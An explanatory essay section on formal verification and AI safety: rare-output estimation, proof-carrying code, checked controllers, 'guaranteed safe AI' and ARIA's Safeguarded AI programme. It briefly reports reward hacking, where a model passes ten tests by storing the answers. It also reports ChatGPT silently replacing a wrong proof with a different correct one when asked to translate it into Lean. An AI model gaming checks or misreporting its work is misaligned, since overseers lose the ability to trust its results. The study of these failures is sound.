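### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on small transformers. They first ran the models on about four billion random inputs to measure how often certain rare tokens came up. Each estimation method then had only about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in random sampling.

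Importance sampling draws more of the inputs that are likely to produce the rare output, then corrects for oversampling them. In the two-unit network, y exceeds 0.99 with probability 0.0001, so 1,000 uniform inputs would probably include no such case. If we instead draw 1,000 inputs from two squares of side 0.02 in the corners where y is largest, about 125 will have y above 0.99. Those squares contain 0.0008 of the probability, so the estimate is 0.125 × 0.0008 = 0.0001.

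The other methods do not search for an input that triggers the output. One of them splits the network's activations just before its output scores into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, so 65,000 runs give about four billion combinations. The table shows average errors for two of the models over eight kinds of input, and lower errors are better.

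| Method | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Bell curve fitted to the gap between scores | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Recombined parts | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Importance sampling, each input token drawn separately | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Importance sampling, by a random walk through inputs | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Importance sampling did best on average, but when an output's trigger is too hard to find, such as a secret password, only the methods that do not look for triggers could estimate the output's probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it estimates their probability as zero. Removing the correlations between the numbers in a network does not make them independent, and methods that assume independence tend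 to overestimate the probability of rare events.

The paper's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. To estimate how often a score exceeds 10, one could estimate how often it exceeds 4, how often scores above 4 also exceed 7, and how often scores above 7 also exceed 10, then multiply the three frequencies. If each is one in 100, the product is one in a million, and a few thousand samples are enough for each step. The hard part is generating typical inputs with scores above 4 or 7.

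In 2025 the Alignment Research Center narrowed its goal to estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computation. In January 2026 it published a set of tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 weights, as test cases. The largest one its researchers thought they more or less understood had 32 weights.

### The price of a full proof

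In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues measured how much computation it takes to prove a claim about a network's average performance. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, and wrote 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on accuracy when all lists are equally likely.

The most direct proof runs the network on every possible list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. It gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number in the list multiplies the number of runs by 64. Shorter proofs relied on an understanding of how the network finds the largest number. They took less computation, but the minimum accuracy they guaranteed was usually below the network's true accuracy. Better explanations of the network gave tighter bounds.

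The main obstacle was that a trained network's weights differ slightly, and with no apparent pattern, from any simple explanation of them. A proof has to allow for all these small errors pushing in the wrong direction at once, and the allowances add up across the network. Someone making a heuristic estimate could presume that the errors mostly cancel out. That is often reasonable, but adversarial examples show that small effects can do a lot of damage when they all point the same way.

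### When the input distribution is a guess

The main objection to bounding a failure probability is that the input distribution is a guess, and the result can be very sensitive to it. Suppose that a controller fails exactly when the size of the error in a sensor reading exceeds four times the standard deviation that the engineers assumed. If the errors are Gaussian, a correct calculation from that assumption gives a failure probability of about 6 in 100,000. If the true standard deviation is 20 percent larger than assumed, the true probability is about 86 in 100,000, or 14 times as high.

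One reply is to fit the distribution to data. For the census networks, Boetius and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to the records, so their fairness results reflect how age, education and working hours are related in that population. People can inspect the fitted distribution and test it on new records. But it is a second learned model, and it may be least accurate for rare combinations because the data contain few examples of them.

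Proofs also make engineers less dependent on a single distribution, because a box that a verifier has proved safe remains safe under any distribution. If the distribution changes, the program only has to add up the boxes' new probabilities. Sampled estimates lack this advantage because they don't show whether any individual region is safe.

In randomised smoothing, the program generates the noise, so its distribution is known. But predicting how often the smoothed classifier will be right still requires guessing what images it will receive. The 49 percent figure is an average over 500 ImageNet photographs, and it may be quite different for images from a car's camera.

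None of these replies provides a distribution for street scenes. The inputs in these experiments were a few physical quantities, a few facts about a person, noise around an existing image, or tokens drawn by a known rule, and in each case somebody could write down how likely an input was. Engineers can do that for the pedestrian detector when the input is noise in a photograph they already have, but not when it is a photograph the car will take.

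## Can a system be made safe without verifying its learned part?

Engineers can sometimes make a system safe without proving anything about its network, by having a small, trusted program accept or reject each answer or action the network proposes. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but one multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right, whether a mathematician or a neural network found them.

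The arrangement is only as good as the rule the checker applies. It works best in mathematics, where the rules for a valid proof are exact.

### Proofs from an untrusted author

Lean's checker is a small logical core like Isabelle's, called the kernel. It applies the same rules whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved Christopher Sogg's 1991 local smoothing conjecture, which limits how long waves can stay extremely focused. Mathematicians had already proved it in two dimensions, and the new proof covers every dimension. According to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, a Ukrainian news report, the models finished the proof on 18 October and a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

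A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why mathematicians trust a proof that nobody can read. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several of these versions on the proof, which confirmed every step.

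George Necula had applied the same idea to programs in 1997, under the name proof-carrying code. Suppose a computer's owner wants to run a stranger's program that sorts network traffic, but allows it to read only bytes 0 to 63 of each packet.

1. For every instruction "read byte i", the owner's software writes down the condition 0 ≤ i ≤ 63, much as Floyd's method does.
2. The stranger sends a proof of all these conditions along with the program.
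3. The owner's computer checks the proof before it runs anything.

The stranger does the hard work of constructing the proof, and the owner doesn't need to know who the stranger is. An attacker who alters the program on its way gains little, because the computer rejects the altered program unless the proof is still valid for it, in which case it obeys the rule too.

### Proving the wrong theorem

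An AI system can write the program instead of the stranger. David Dalrymple, who designed a research programme on this for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that proofs are much harder to cheat than tests. Suppose developers reward a model whenever its sorting program passes ten tests. The model can earn the reward with a program that only stores the ten right answers, but there is no valid proof that such a program sorts every list.

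A weak specification makes cheating possible again. If it requires only that the output be sorted, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and this is easy to prove. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Mathematicians face this risk when an AI system translates a problem into Lean. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42 percent of them came with a complete Lean proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

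Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may not match the written one, so Lean can accept it while the written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate this proof into Lean, it instead wrote a correct proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

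Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

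Such differences don't matter to someone who needs only the theorem, such as a computer's owner who wants proof that a program has the right property. Mistranslating the property is much more serious, and Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. People therefore have to check the formal statement themselves, which is practical if it is short.

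The length of a proof matters less than it used to. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of ARIA's programme, cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit, a job that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's ratio of about 23 lines of proof per line of code, proving such a program correct would take about 370,000 lines, roughly 2 percent of the length of the Riemann proof. Somebody would still have to specify what the toolkit should do. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code that runs on millions of Android devices.

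### Overriding a learned controller

Engineers can also use a checker with moving machines if they can describe the motion with equations. A learned controller proposes each action, and a simple rule replaces any action that could take the machine out of a region the engineers have proved safe.

Suppose that a car is approaching a parked lorry. Let d be the distance between them in metres and v the car's speed in metres per second. The engineers assume that full braking reduces the speed by at least 5 metres per second every second, that full acceleration adds at most 2, and that the controller chooses a new action every half second. The car then needs at most v²/10 metres to stop, or 40 metres at a speed of 20 (72 kilometres an hour). The safe region contains every state in which

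d ≥ v²/10.

Before accepting an action, the rule calculates where the car could be half a second later and how fast it could be going. If that state is outside the safe region, the car brakes fully. With full acceleration from 20 metres per second, the car covers 10.25 metres in half a second, reaches 21 metres per second and then needs 44.1 metres to stop. The rule therefore allows full acceleration only if the lorry is at least 54.35 metres away.

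| Distance to the lorry, at a speed of 20 | Network proposes full acceleration | Network proposes constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | accepted | accepted |
| 52 m | car brakes instead | accepted |
| 45 m | car brakes instead | car brakes instead |

To prove the rule safe, engineers show that d ≥ v²/10 is an invariant, like the one in Hoare's division program.

1. The car starts in the safe region.
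2. An accepted action keeps it there for the next half second, because the rule has checked the end of that half second and the margin, d − v²/10, only shrinks until then.
3. Full braking also keeps it there, because the stopping distance falls at least as fast as the distance to the lorry. In half a second of braking from a speed of 20, the car covers 9.375 metres, and its stopping distance falls from 40 metres to 30.625.
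4. Since v²/10 is never negative, d is never negative either, so the car does not hit the lorry.

This proof does not involve the network, so the network can have any number of weights, and developers can retrain it every night without repeating the proof.

Platzer (2024), in *Intersymbolic AI*, describes a family of approaches in which people prove facts about a machine's motion and a learned controller chooses its actions. Platzer points out that developers who can only test a system from outside, without equations, can get at most statistical guarantees, even for fairly simple continuous motion.

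The guarantee fails if the equations are wrong. Suppose the road is wet and full braking reduces the speed by only 3.5 metres per second every second. A car that began accelerating 54.35 metres from the lorry needs 63 metres to stop but has only 44.1, so it hits the lorry at about 41 kilometres an hour. If the engineers had assumed 3.5 from the start, the rule would require 73.25 metres before full acceleration, but the car would also be slower on dry roads.

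They can also test the equations while the car is driving. Stefan Mitsch and Platzer developed ModelPlex, which turns a proved model into conditions that a program can check against sensor readings. After half a second of full braking from a speed of 20, the speed should be at most 17.5. If it is 18.25, the brakes are weaker than assumed, and the car should leave larger gaps from then on, although this does not help if it is already too close to stop.

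The rule also requires a value for d. If a vision network measures d, safety still depends on that network, and when the network misses a pedestrian, the rule allows the car to accelerate as if the road were empty. In a similar example from Platzer, a logical program can conclude that it is not raining from "rain makes the road wet" and "the road is not wet", but judging from an image whether the road is wet is a task for a neural network. Overrides are therefore most convincing when other sensors supply the measurements, as radar can for the distance to a lorry.

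### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed using this arrangement for powerful AI in general and called it "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts. A world model is an explicit mathematical description of how actions change the world. A safety specification defines which consequences are unacceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or that it fails with at most a certain probability.

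The argument for the approach has five premises:

1. People will give AI systems tasks in which one failure could be a catastrophe, and tests cannot show that such failures are rare enough.
2. People, with help from AI, can build a world model that covers everything relevant that could happen.
3. They can define the harm they want to avoid in the terms of that model.
4. AI systems can find the proofs, and a small program can check them.
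5. People will use only systems that pass the check.

If all five premises are true, the risk stays below the chosen limit even though nobody understands the network that designed the system. The argument for the first premise is the same as for aircraft software, where testing for a failure rate of one in a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years.

Ammann suggests specifying a limit on the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the system did nothing. Suppose a storm gives a power grid a 2 percent chance of a blackout tonight if its operators change nothing. A plan that lowers the chance to 1 percent should pass, but a fixed limit of 0.1 percent would rule out both the plan and doing nothing.

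A certificate for such a limit can be a formula. It relies on a theorem that if a quantity is never negative and its average never rises from one step to the next, then the probability that it ever reaches a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level.

Suppose a warehouse robot is three metres from a ledge. At each step it moves one metre away from the ledge with probability 0.9 and one metre towards it with probability 0.1. Give each position the value (1/9)ᵏ, where k is the distance to the ledge in metres. The average value after one step is

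0.9 × (1/9)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.1 × (1/9)ᵏ⁻¹ = (0.1 + 0.9) × (1/9)ᵏ = (1/9)ᵏ,

so it never rises. The value at the ledge is 1. The robot therefore has a probability of at most (1/9)³, or about 0.14 percent, of ever reaching the ledge, however long it runs.

The formula takes some insight to find but only one line of algebra to check. For complicated machines, Ammann proposes training a network to serve as the formula. The checker must then confirm that the average never rises from any state, which again requires a proof about a neural network. That network can be much smaller than the AI system that produced it, and the AI system itself doesn't have to be verified.

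### When nobody knows which model is right

Also in 2024, Bengio and colleagues dealt with uncertainty about the world model. Their method keeps a list of rival theories, gives each a probability and updates it with Bayes' theorem as data arrive. Before allowing an action, a guard program calculates how harmful the action could be under the theories that are still plausible.

In an invented example, three theories about a chemical plant started with equal probabilities, and an AI system now proposes to open a valve.

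| Theory | Probability after the data | Probability that opening the valve causes harm, if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.3 |

The weighted average of the last column is about 0.003, but if theory C is true, the real risk is nearly a hundred times as high. A cautious guard needs a way to determine when it can safely ignore C.

We can answer this with the theorem that gave the robot's limit. One divided by the true theory's probability starts at 3. If the data come from the true theory, the average of this quantity never rises, so it has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 60. With 95 percent confidence, the true theory's probability therefore never falls to 1/60, or about 0.017. Theory C's probability is below that, so the guard can ignore the theory, and the risk is at most 0.002. For 99 percent confidence, the threshold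 is 1/300, or about 0.003. Theory C's probability is above that, so the limit on the risk rises to 0.3 and the guard should keep the valve closed.

This guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list. People could try to ensure this by making the list very long. But if a million theories started out equally likely, the guard could ignore one at 95 percent confidence only after its probability had fallen below one in 20 million. Until then, a single theory that predicted harm would be enough to block an action. It is also impossible to calculate the probabilities exactly for long lists. Bengio and colleagues hope that neural networks can approximate them, but an error in the approximation could make the limit wrong.

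### Objections to the argument

Critics have focused on the world model. They argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules for a program to reason from, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the present state of the world precisely enough to predict much. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that nobody knows what much of human RNA does, and that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

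Supporters can reply that a world model may be cautious instead of exact. The braking proof, for example, needs only a lower limit on how well the brakes work, not a theory of tyres. This reply works well for cars and power grids, because engineers know roughly which possibilities the model must allow for. It is much weaker for a new molecule, because nobody knows which possibilities are safe to exclude, and if the model excluded none, the molecule could never be approved. Ammann accepts that models of subjects such as ecology and epidemics may have to be checked for consistency rather than correctness. ONCOCIN's builders could also check their rules for consistency, but passing that check did not mean the rules were true.

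Harm is as hard to specify as a pedestrian. Supporters can restrict the specification to particular harms, such as a blackout or a collision, but the proof then doesn't cover harms that nobody listed. Ammann also wants the people affected to deliberate about which risks are acceptable. That could settle how low the limit should be, but somebody would still have to express the harm in the model's variables.

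Fetzer's argument about physical machines has a practical version here, because a proof about a drone's design does not show that the drone on the runway was built to that design. Ammann lists as an open problem how to give a buyer reason to believe that a proof concerns the system on offer and not another one. A software buyer can run the checker on the program itself, as in Necula's scheme, whereas a hardware buyer has to rely on inspections and seals, which are evidence but not proof. Such evidence can still be useful. In an American military research programme called HACMS, professional attackers spent a long time trying to break into vehicles that ran verified software, including a helicopter, and the verified parts withstood the attacks.

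The premise that AI can find the proofs has held up best. In 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that AI would soon write proofs of the necessary length, but the Riemann proof has removed most of that doubt. That proof does not support the other premises, because the Riemann hypothesis was already defined exactly and concerns numbers rather than molecules.

The last premise, that people will use only systems that pass the check, has held up worst. Hatfield-Dodds objected that building verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive, and the history of ARIA's programme supports the objection.

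### How ARIA changed its plans

In mid-2024, ARIA started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let other AI systems act in critical areas only with a mathematical guarantee. Successful demonstrations were meant to persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only in this way.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given £18 million to one organisation to train specialised models. ARIA said general models were improving so fast they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The money went to an open-source toolkit for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs.

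ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had assumed companies might not make AI publicly available if it could also do serious harm, but by then they were doing so. Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now concentrates on cybersecurity, where a specification can be a rule about which data a program may read and the world model can be a description of a processor. Existing projects on physical systems continue. In one, the company HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

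Hatfield-Dodds also favours using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for making AI itself safe. Ammann's thesis is partly consistent with this view, because how much AI can help with verification still depends on how reliable the AI is.
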